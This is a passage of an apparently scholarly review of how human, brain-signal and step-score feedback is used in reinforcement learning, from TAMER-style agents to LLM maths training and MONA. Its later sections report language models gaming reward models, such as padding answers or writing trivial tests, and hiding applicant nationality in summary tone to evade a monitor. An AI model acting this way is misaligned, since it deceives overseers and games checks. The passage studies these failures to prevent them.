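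Advise did not need an exact value of C. When the labels were 80 per cent correct, estimating C at 55 per cent made Advise behave almost as if it had no feedback, while estimating it at 100 per cent sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy in other cases, especially if feedback is very infrequent.

C also doesn't depend on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger game with more than 33,000 states, Advise with its usual setting still sped up learning. The other three methods had almost no effect, because their weights, tuned for the small game, faded too early.

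Like Knox and Stone's experiments, this one compared different ways of using the same kind of feedback. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) instead compared two kinds of feedback. Ten people rated an agent's last action, and ten others suggested its next one. The suggestions were more accurate, and people were willing to give them for longer. These results are a reason to ask for suggestions, but they don't show where in the learning algorithm a given signal should be used. The study also describes Advise as a method that asks for suggested actions, whereas Griffith and colleagues used labels for actions the agent had already taken.

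### Delayed feedback and neural networks

*DQN-TAMER* compared ways of adding human feedback, using neural networks instead of tables and linear models. Its agent trains Q and H separately and picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, so it uses action biasing. Both weights start at 1, and the weight on H shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps. The paper also describes an extra reward function, but that belongs to a comparison agent.

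The main test used an 8-by-8 maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.01 per step. A program gave feedback of +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In some conditions the feedback arrived up to two steps late, came less often or stopped after 30 attempts. The results were averages over 30 runs.

Adding the feedback to the reward improved on an ordinary DQN only when the feedback arrived without delay. DQN-TAMER was the most robust to delayed or infrequent feedback. When the feedback stopped, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task reward. The same pattern appeared in a taxi game where the agent had to pick up a passenger and deliver them.

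The result under delayed feedback does not isolate the effect of where feedback enters the algorithm, because only DQN-TAMER used a fitted model that spread each signal over recent steps. The reward-shaping agent added feedback directly to the reward, and it might have handled the delay better with the same model. The feedback was also negative for every step away from the goal, so the agent could not gain by moving in loops to collect praise, which is a risk of reward shaping with real trainers.

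Later deep-learning studies offer less direct evidence. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) used language models to guide simulated robot arms on four tasks. When the language model provided action values, peak performance was about 250 per cent better than with the best method in which a language model wrote the reward. But the two methods also used different guidance, so the advantage may not come from adding it to the value estimate rather than the reward.

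*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) tested the fading schedule from PIES on an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent's own program generates, usually to encourage exploration. The agent did well at first, but its performance collapsed as the weight approached 0 halfway through training and never recovered. The paper concludes that the method has difficulty benefiting from the bonus while preserving the best policy. However, this test applied the weight to the reward, so each reduction changed what the agent's values had to predict. The original PIES avoids this by keeping the advice out of Q.

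Two methods extend the older ideas to language-model advice. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) mixes a language model's advice with the agent's own policy and adjusts the balance according to uncertainty. In a grid task, this improved success rates and learning speed over unguided agents and uncalibrated advice, but it was not compared with using the same advice as reward. *MIRA* (2026) adds language-model guidance to the advantage in the policy update and fades it out, so that the task reward determines the final policy. Knox and Stone advised against changing the update itself in this way, although they tested only methods that learn action values.

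Using deep networks, Santaniello and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They added the same brain signal to action values and to the reward, but did not test using it only to choose actions.

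## Brain signals as feedback

Santaniello and colleagues took a signal from blood flow in people's brains and added it to rewards and action values. Most other researchers use the brain's electrical activity, which responds to an error within a fraction of a second. Neither method requires the person to speak or press anything, so people with motor or speech impairments could use either. But a program has to decode the signal, and decoders make many mistakes, so the learning algorithm has to work despite them.

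### Error-related potentials

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. When people notice an error, their recordings show a series of peaks and dips called an error-related potential. Researchers find it by averaging the recordings of errors and of correct actions separately, then subtracting one average from the other. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) lists seven kinds, including responses to the person's own mistakes, to a device that misreads a command, and to the mistakes of a machine the person is only watching.

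The pattern varies between experiments. People watching a cursor showed peaks at about 200 and 330 milliseconds with a dip between them. People watching a robot showed one peak at 300 milliseconds and a dip at 400. The review found no fixed waveform for any of the seven kinds, so a decoder has to learn the pattern from labelled recordings. The decoder usually outputs "error" or "no error", or a probability of error, p. It does not indicate which action would have been right.

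Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether people could give the same feedback by pressing keys. They asked online workers to label every move of an agent in a maze. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, workers correctly labelled 74 per cent of the right moves and 53 per cent of the wrong ones. When it moved every half second, these figures fell to 56 and 22 per cent, even after the researchers removed trials in which workers labelled fewer than half the moves. Missed key presses probably explain much of the decline.

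### Blood-oxygen signals

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the front of the head and measures changes in blood oxygen. The response lags behind events by 5 to 7 seconds, so it cannot single out one quick movement. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS signals from 25 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two game-playing agents. They cut the recordings into overlapping windows, mostly 5 to 7 seconds long, and trained decoders to predict how well the agent was acting at the end of each window.

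The labels were based on the agent's behaviour rather than the person's opinion of it. In the sessions where people only watched, the program switched the agent from good to poor actions partway through an attempt and labelled everything after the switch as poor. For a graded label, it measured the average distance between the agent's action and the actions of ten near-optimal policies.

### How often the decoders are right

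*Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested EEG decoders while sounds and vibrations accompanied an agent's moves through a maze, sometimes contradicting what people saw. The table compares its results with those of the EEG games and the fNIRS robot task. AUC is the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

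| Source | Signal and task | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | EEG, three simple games | AUC 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | EEG, maze with sounds and vibrations | 77% to 91% correct | about 50% |
| Santaniello and colleagues (2025) | fNIRS, robot arm, two classes | F1 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| | The same, three classes | F1 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.33 |
| | Two classes, people new to the decoder | F1 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.50 |

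The maze result may be too high. Participants pressed a button when they saw an error, and Liu and colleagues centred each error recording on that press. They centred the other recordings on the agent's arrival at a junction, so the decoder could have learned to recognise a button press.

The fNIRS decoders did little better than chance on new people. Brains differ, but overlapping windows may also have inflated the decoders' scores on people they were trained on. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so if some were used for training and others for testing, a decoder could score well by matching test windows to nearly identical training windows. EEG decoders transferred better, at least between tasks. Xu and colleagues trained one on a game of catching eggs, and it had an AUC of 0.81 on the maze.

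In a further analysis of 12 people in the maze, the decoder correctly classified an average of 73 per cent of wrong moves and 70 per cent of right ones. If a program gives −1 for every detected error, wrong moves get −0.73 on average and right moves −0.30. When the feedback serves as an action value, only the gap of 0.43 matters. When the agent sums it as reward, every correct step carries an average penalty of 0.30. On an endless path of correct steps, the discounted total is −30 at γ = 0.99, which gives the agent an incentive to end the attempt by any means.

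False alarms also become a larger share of the feedback as the agent improves. With this decoder, about 89 per cent of the detected errors are false once the agent errs on only one move in 20. Averaging over many trials doesn't remove all of the decoder's mistakes, because some depend on the situation. Decoding was 77 per cent accurate when the agent moved to a wrong cell, but 72 per cent when it wrongly stayed where it was.

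### Error probabilities as reward

Adding the decoder's output to the reward is the simplest use of an error-related potential. In some tasks, this is the same as using the output as an action value. Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, trained a program to work out which hand movement a person was imagining. The program received a reward of 1 if its guess produced no error signal and 0 if it produced one. A guess has no effect on what the person imagines next, so its value includes no later rewards. They assumed perfect error detection, so their experiment does not test how the method handles decoder mistakes.

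*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (July 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles, a task in which each action affects what happens next. The task reward covered only success and collisions. The program added w(1 − p) to this reward, where w is a weight. The EEG came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, and for most of them decoders classified the responses with 70 to 90 per cent accuracy.

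In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of test attempts with the EEG reward, in none with the task reward alone, and in 54 per cent with a detailed reward written by engineers. These results show that an arm can learn from feedback with realistic EEG noise, but nobody watched this arm while it was learning, so they do not show how well people's brains would judge it.

A second study with the same recordings, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used α(0.5 − p) instead, where α is the weight. The feedback is positive when an error is unlikely, negative when it is likely, and close to 0 when an error is about as likely as not.

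| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The weight of 0.3 was then used with each of the 12 people's decoders, and for nearly all of them learning was faster than with the task reward alone. The researchers suggest that larger weights amplify decoder noise and make the arm too cautious. Summing may also be responsible, because at a weight of 0.5 an arm that never seems to make an error can collect up to 0.25 per step without picking anything up. That would fit the low success rate and few collisions.

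The best weights in the two studies, 0.3 here and 0.7 in July, are hard to compare because the tasks, training times and possibly the size of the task reward differed.

The two formulas differ only by a constant of 0.5 per step, but this can change whether looping or finishing is worth more. Suppose the decoder from the maze analysis, with outputs of 0 or 1, provides the feedback in the A-B-G example, and the weight is 1. With 1 − p, a forward step earns 0.70 on average and a step back earns 0.27. At γ = 0.9, looping from B is worth about 4.74 and finishing only 1.70. With 0.5 − p, looping is worth −0.26 and finishing 1.20. The constant probably did no harm in the July study because every training attempt lasted 1,000 steps, so the arm could not gain extra feedback by finishing later.

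### Predicting the brain's response from images

If the reward needs fresh brain recordings at every step, a person has to be recorded throughout training. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, avoided this by fitting a feedback model to brain responses. They recorded EEG from 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning. Surprising events like this produce a peak in the EEG, called the P3, after 300 to 500 milliseconds. The P3 was much larger when the drivers had to brake themselves than when a program braked for them. It can appear when nobody has done anything wrong, so it is not strictly an error signal.

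A small neural network learned to predict with 82 per cent accuracy, from images of the road, whether the response would be strong. During training, the driving agent lost up to 1 point per step when the network predicted a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and a small amount for standing still, and earned a reward for keeping a good distance.

In tests of emergency braking, the agent with the brain-based penalty had a driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same learning algorithm without the penalty and 66 for an agent with a reward model fitted to 2,000 human comparisons of video clips. In a left-turn task, the scores were 57 with the penalty, 45 without it and 49 with the comparison-based reward. The researchers trained five agents per method, and the braking scores varied so much between agents that the lead over the comparison-based reward is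 uncertain. It is also unclear how much the brain data added, because a network that simply learned to recognise dangerous scenes might have helped as well.

This penalty depends only on the state, so it is the same for braking and accelerating in a given scene. Adding it to the action scores when the agent chooses would not change which action it picks. The penalty can guide the agent only as a reward, which lowers the value of actions that lead to alarming scenes. Button presses in the earlier experiments mainly compared actions within a state, so the best place to add them may not be the best place to add this penalty.

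### Turning judgements of actions into a reward

Xu and colleagues wanted to use a signal about actions as reward without counting future consequences twice. Their first, simple method subtracted a penalty whenever the decoder detected an error. This sped up learning in their games but needed a brain response to every step, about 2,070 per person in the maze. In their main method, each person watched only 10 or 20 recorded attempts before training began.

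The program then fitted action values, Q_h, to the decoded labels. It assumed that the person had a policy in mind that chose each action with probability

π(s,a) = e^(Q_h(s,a)/T) / Σ e^(Q_h(s,a')/T)

where the sum is over all the actions a' in the state and T is a constant. Fitting raised the probability of actions that drew no error signal and lowered the probability of those that did. Because the model works with probabilities, a few wrong labels need not reverse its ranking of the actions.

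To turn these values into a reward, the natural choice is

r_h = Q_h(s,a) − γ max Q_h(s',a')

This reverses the one-step update by computing the reward r_h from the action values Q_h. If an agent sums r_h correctly, the best action values it can learn are Q_h, so the feedback isn't counted twice. But when Xu and colleagues tried this, learning could become unstable.

The labels explain why. They only compare the actions within a state, and adding the same number to all the values in a state leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. The fitted network can therefore assign a state almost any overall level, especially where there are few labels. In the A-B-G example, suppose the fit gives 0.5 for going on from B and 0 for stepping back. The robot has only one action in A, so the labels say nothing about its value, and the network might give it 5. The converted rewards are then

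- 5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.55 for the step from A to B
- 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5 for stepping back from B
- 0.5 for going on to G

An arbitrary level t(s) adds t(s) − γt(s') to the reward, which is potential-based shaping with −t as the potential. The best policy therefore stays the same, but the agent has to learn from large rewards that carry no information about the task.

To fix this, the program also learned t. It chose the level of each state to make the converted rewards as small as possible in absolute size, over both the labelled attempts and a set of random steps that no person had judged. With one copy of each step in the example, the best levels give 0 for both forward steps and −0.5 for stepping back. This removes the arbitrary 5 and turns the praise into a penalty for the wrong move, so there is no loop to exploit.

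Xu and colleagues also multiplied the converted reward by a weight that started at 3 and halved about every 55 attempts. In tests with two people's labels, removing either the learned levels or the fading weight slowed learning. The full method also beat a simpler one that used a neural network's predictions of the error labels as reward. It made learning about 2.25 times as fast as without feedback and used 76 per cent fewer brain responses than the simple penalty.

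### NEURO-LOOP

Santaniello and colleagues (2026) call their method NEURO-LOOP. They used the robot-arm part of the fNIRS dataset, with recordings from 21 people who watched the arm, controlled it, or both. When people watched, about half of the arm's actions were deliberately poor. A simulated robot then had to learn to find a cube, pick it up and put it in the right place.

The robot used an actor-critic method, in which the actor learns to choose the actions that the critic values most. It also used hindsight relabelling, described earlier, and prioritised replay, which repeats some stored steps more often than others, normally based on the size of each step's value error.

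Training went as follows:

1. Once the robot reached a chosen success rate, the program started to train it on the recorded steps. In the main experiment this rate was 0, so the recordings came first.
2. For each recorded step, the decoder predicted a class y, such as "optimal" or "not optimal", and gave its confidence c.
3. The program replaced one quantity x, which was the reward, the Q-value or the replay priority, with

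   n = k(x + cμ[y])

Here μ[y] is the expected value of x for steps in class y, and k is a scaling factor. (The paper calls this factor β, but it multiplies x as well as the feedback.)
4. When the recordings ran out, the robot went back to learning from its own attempts.

The baseline robot learned from the same recorded steps without the brain signal, so it had just as much data. Each learning curve averaged five runs using the best value of k.

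| Where the signal entered | Result |
|---|---|
| Q-value | Clearly better than the baseline |
| Reward, Q-value and priority together | Clearly better than the baseline |
| Replay priority | Small gain in most conditions |
| Reward | About the same as the baseline |

Changing a step's priority changes how often the program learns from it, but not its reward or value target. The researchers think the gain was small because the baseline already set priorities well.

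The researchers flipped the decoder's output at random with increasing probability. Performance fell towards the baseline when the feedback changed the Q-value, but hardly changed when it was added to the reward. They conclude that the gains from changing the Q-value came from the brain signal and not from another effect of the method.

In brain recordings from people who had watched the robot, continuous labels worked best for changing the Q-value. Labels with three classes did worst overall on these recordings, probably because the decoder made more mistakes with them. In recordings from people who had controlled the robot, labels with two or three classes worked better than continuous ones. With both kinds of recordings combined, labels with two classes worked best.

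The results at a flipping probability of 0.5 complicate the conclusion about noise. On the watching data, the results for two classes fell to the level of those for three, which still beat the baseline in most conditions. But a two-class label that is flipped half the time contains no information about the original label, so some of the gain may have come from the formula's effect on the numbers, regardless of the label. The confidence c could also have carried some information, if the flipping left it intact.

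The brain signal helped most when the recordings came at the start of training. It helped somewhat when they came after the robot had reached a 20 per cent success rate, and not at all when they came later. The robot also learned faster from recordings of people watching it than from recordings of people controlling it. The people controlling it were not experts and often failed to reach the goal.

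### Why the reward made no difference

Santaniello and colleagues believe that changing the Q-value worked best because it influences the policy most directly. This is plausible because the robot's actor learns from the critic's values, but directness alone cannot explain the gap. The critic's targets include the reward, so by the one-step identity shown earlier, the same feedback would have taught the robot the same thing whether it was added to the reward or to the Q-value.

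The abstract describes a change to the Q-targets, while the methods section refers to the Q-value. If the program changed the values that the actor learns from but not the critic's targets, the identity would not apply, and the method would be closer to applying feedback when the agent chooses an action. If it did change the targets, something else must have differed.

The formula gives the two signals different scales because μ is an expected reward in one case and an expected Q-value in the other. If the reward is −1 per step until the robot succeeds and γ is 0.98, as in the original hindsight experiments, good and bad steps usually receive the same reward. The average rewards for the two classes might therefore be −0.8 and −1, while their average Q-values might be −10 and −40. With a confidence of 0.7, changing the label from bad to good would raise the reward by 0.14 and the Q-value by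 21. Even if the 0.14 increase recurred at every later step, its discounted sum would be only 7.

The scaling factor k could widen the gap, because multiplying a whole target by k also multiplies the next state's value, which changes the discount factor. But k cannot fully explain the gap, which also appeared in the noise test, where k was 1.

Clipping can erase a signal that is added to the reward. With the same invented numbers, the changed reward is −1.56 for a step labelled good and −1.70 for one labelled bad. An endless path of good steps would be worth −78, and one of bad steps −85. If the program clips targets at −50, as the original hindsight program did, both become −50 and the difference between them is lost. Adding the signal after clipping would preserve it.

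As shown earlier, hindsight relabelling erases feedback already added to the reward, but not feedback added to the target afterwards. The brain signal could therefore have disappeared from the reward but stayed in the Q-value.

The paper does not give the values of μ, the scale of the reward or any clipping limits. It also does not state whether relabelling comes before or after the signal, or whether the decoder was trained on the recordings it labelled. If it was, its labels were probably more accurate than its F1 scores suggest.

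If the robot had been summing a strong signal, random labels should have made its learning worse. In the noise test they made almost no difference, which suggests that the signal in the reward was too weak to matter or never reached the value targets. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that brain signals cannot work as reward. Santaniello and colleagues consider their result consistent with the July 2025 robot-arm study, but in that study the EEG reward raised the success rate from 0 to 39 per cent.

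To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add the same number, in the same units, to the reward in one run and to the target in another, making both additions after relabelling and clipping. If both runs use the same random seed, the two robots should learn identically.

### Compared with the 2012 experiments

NEURO-LOOP's results are compatible with Knox and Stone's 2012 finding that feedback helps less the more it alters the value update, though they seem to contradict it at first. In both experiments, changing the reward worked less well than changing Q. NEURO-LOOP did not include an equivalent of Knox and Stone's best methods, which used feedback only to choose actions.

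"Q augmentation" also means different things in the two papers. Knox and Stone's version is close to choosing different starting values, whereas NEURO-LOOP changes the values or targets of recorded steps. NEURO-LOOP stops making these changes when the recordings run out, so later experience can correct mistakes in the signal.

NEURO-LOOP also differed in using brain signals instead of button presses, and neural networks instead of linear value functions. Its task was harder, and its baseline already used the recorded steps, hindsight relabelling and prioritised replay.

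## Step scores and approval in training language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or, in many experiments with maths problems, the next step of reasoning. In the simplest form of training, the program samples several answers, scores each finished answer and makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a program that compares the answer with the correct one, or from an outcome reward model, a network that predicts whether an answer is right. Every step in an answer gets the same credit, including a mistaken step in an answer that turns out right.

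A process reward model scores each step separately. The first of these models learned from human judgements. For PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues used in 2023, annotators judged each step of many solutions. Because this is expensive, later projects mostly have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it succeeds. As with button presses, the designer can have the program sum either kind of score over later steps or treat each score as a judgement of its own step.

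### What a step score estimates

Suppose a model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time when given only the question, and in one attempt it writes a correct solution in four steps. A score for each step could measure whether the step is correct, the chance of eventual success after it (a value), or how much the step changes that chance (an advantage).

| Step | Correctness | Value | Advantage |
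|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Set up the equation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Solve the equation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| State the answer | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Suppose that on another attempt the model makes a mistake in the third step, which lowers the chance of success to 0.1, and then states a wrong answer. If the program sums the scores with γ = 1, the model can make up for the mistake in its total score by padding the solution.

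| Solution | Sum of correctness | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 2 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, with the question restated five more times | 7 | 3.3 | −0.4 |

Restating the question is a correct step and leaves the chance of success at 40 per cent, so each repeat adds to the total under the first two readings. When advantages are summed, the intermediate chances of success cancel, as with potentials, so the total is always the final chance of success (1 or 0) minus the initial 0.4.

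If the program uses each score only to choose the next step, ranking the options by value gives the same order as ranking them by advantage. Scores based only on correctness don't distinguish restating the question from setting up the equation, since both steps can be correct.

### Padded solutions and two remedies

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this kind of padding in real training. Their process reward model learned from automatic labels, made by having a language model finish each partial solution eight times and marking the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This rule is lenient: if each attempt had a 40 per cent chance of success, a step that only restated the question would be labelled correct about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁸).

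They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. All the trained versions received a reward for correct final answers.

| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
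| Final answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance broke down later. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, one model wrote five plausible steps and then kept adding steps that contained only a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The process reward model gave the useless steps in the published example only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the solution's total return reached 146. When scores are summed, any positive score rewards the model for adding a useless step, just as small amounts of praise from a human trainer can keep an agent in a loop.

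Clip, the first remedy, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With η = 0.8 and the value scores in the example, each restatement of the question receives −0.4 and the other steps of the correct solution receive 0.

Delta, the second remedy, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no step score because the reward for the final answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. From step k of a solution with K steps, the rewards add up to

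(c_k − c_{k+1}) + (c_{k+1} − c_{k+2}) + … + c_{K−1} = c_k

where c_k is the score of step k. The program still sums rewards, but each step ends up with credit for its own score and the final answer. Delta therefore turns feedback as reward into feedback as value. It has the same form as look-ahead advice with −c as the potential, except that the program does not add the potential back when it chooses an action, so the scores continue to influence the policy.

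The remedies prevented the collapse, but in the table they improved on training with final answers alone by less than one percentage point. Combining Clip and Delta helped in nearly every comparison across six models. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, improved only from 83.3 to 83.4 per cent on MATH when it always chose the most likely token.

### Scoring progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step scores should be advantages, but measured under a different policy from the one in training. They call this second policy the prover. If π is the model in training and μ is the prover, the update multiplies the usual policy-gradient term for each step by

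Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a)

Here α is a weight, Q^π is the model's own chance of reaching the right answer after the step, and A^μ is how much the step changes the prover's chance.

This expression includes only the step's own advantage, and the method depends on that. If the program summed A^μ over the remaining steps, the terms would cancel and leave 1 or 0 for the final answer, minus the prover's chance of success before the current step. Subtracting that chance has no effect on the average update, so the step scores would only give more weight to the reward for the final answer. Without the sum, they add new information. For example, a solution that sets up the right equation and then makes a slip can still earn credit for the equation.

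Using the model's own advantages would add nothing either. Q^π equals A^π plus the state's value, so adding αA^π only multiplies the average update by 1 + α. The prover therefore has to differ from the model, but a very strong prover does not help, because it can succeed after almost any step. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of success after one step and 30 per cent after another. A prover that samples K of the model's solutions and keeps a correct one, if there is one, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the model's chance of success.

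| Solutions sampled by the prover | After the weaker step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

When Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide a search for solutions, a prover with four samples did better than one with two or 32. They then trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with an outcome reward alone, and training was five to six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both models, even though they soon became stronger than the prover.

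In another test, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its value, and the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In theory, this replacement should make no difference if the algorithm can compare all the actions in a state. In practice, it scores only the steps the model samples, and a positive score makes a sampled step more likely. If a strong prover has a 95 per cent chance of success both before and after the model restates the question, the value score for this step is 0.95, while the advantage is 0. Setlur and colleagues report that these models failed to solve the problems, although one of their four printed examples ends with the correct answer. Value scores can therefore cause trouble even when the program does not sum them.

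### Using the worst step instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps correctness scores but changes how training combines them. Its method, PURE, defines the return from each step as the lowest score between that step and the end of the solution, except that steps after the lowest-scoring one get 0. Repeating a step cannot raise the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE multiplies each score c by a weight proportional to e^(−c/T). When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so ordinary summation gives roughly the minimum.

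They trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems. When the step scores were summed, training of the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 per cent before training. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to faulty calculations, so summing the scores rewarded the model for planning without solving anything.

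With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3 per cent using step scores alone, compared with 48.3 per cent for training on final answers. It reached 53.3 per cent when the program also checked final answers for a tenth of the problems. Both versions needed about 30 per cent as many training steps as final-answer training to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

The faster learning is more convincing than the best final score. Nearly all of the combined method's lead at 53.3 per cent comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems. Without AMC23, the combined method averages 46.0 per cent and final answers alone average 45.3 per cent. With the other two models, the leads were 3.8 and 2.7 points and were spread more evenly across the benchmarks. All these figures are for the best checkpoint of each run.

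Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed the model's exploitation of them but did not prevent it. In the run with step scores alone, the model began at about step 270 to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads only the text so far, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. A reply that consists of one harmless step also has no later step that could lower its minimum. Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems stopped this behaviour.

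The final-answer check was also flawed. In a run with doubled step scores, it passed some long, highly repetitive answers because they contained the right result. The model learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates.

These experiments used small models that are now old, all from the Qwen family except those of Setlur and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from early 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Reviewers still treat the problems as current. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes trained models that add correct but unnecessary steps, or use very few, without becoming more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition and reasoning without solving among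 the common failures. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) presents step rewards as a trade-off between finer supervision and the expertise and careful annotation they require. Leading developers publish little about their training rewards, so it is unclear how widely they used step scores in 2026.

### Approval that looks ahead for the agent

A person can easily spot a solution padded with emojis. It is harder to spot a plan whose steps each look acceptable but together cheat the scoring system. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which the agent does not sum rewards across steps and a far-sighted overseer judges each action. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

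r(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Like TAMER, MONA sets γ to 0 and relies on the person to consider the future. The purpose is different, because MONA gives up summation to stop the agent from learning plans that the overseer does not understand.

For example, suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer can judge whether a test is correct, but not whether the tests cover every case, so correct tests score 0.9 whether they are thorough or trivial. The program then scores 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. An ordinary agent learns to write trivial tests because they bring its total to 1.9 instead of 1.5. Under MONA, both kinds of test score 0.9, so the agent has no incentive to make its later work easier. It also has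 no incentive to write thorough tests unless the overseer gives them at least slightly more approval.

Farquhar and colleagues state the general argument as a theorem about incentives. When choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The theorem describes what training encourages, but does not guarantee that a trained agent will behave accordingly.

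### Three tests with the same feedback

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards and approval, so the comparison isolates the effect of summing them over later steps.

The first setting resembled the example above. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to leave room for improvement. They ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, because the model wrote correct tests that were trivial to pass. The MONA models scored higher on a separate set of good tests. Both kinds of model tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

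In the second setting, the same kind of model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions without triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

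In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it, so the monitor's penalty did not cause the hiding. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with a box, push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. An agent that planned only one step ahead and received perfect approval did the task as intended. Agents with longer planning horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with heavy noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

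### Approval must not come from outcomes

Many automatic step scores are unsuitable as approval in MONA. A score that comes from sampled continuations depends on what happens after the step, including any cheating. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan applications by having a frozen copy of the model finish each attempt and using the quality of its decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this helped the frozen copy decide correctly. This happened even though training did not sum rewards across the agent's steps, because the approval already included the outcome.

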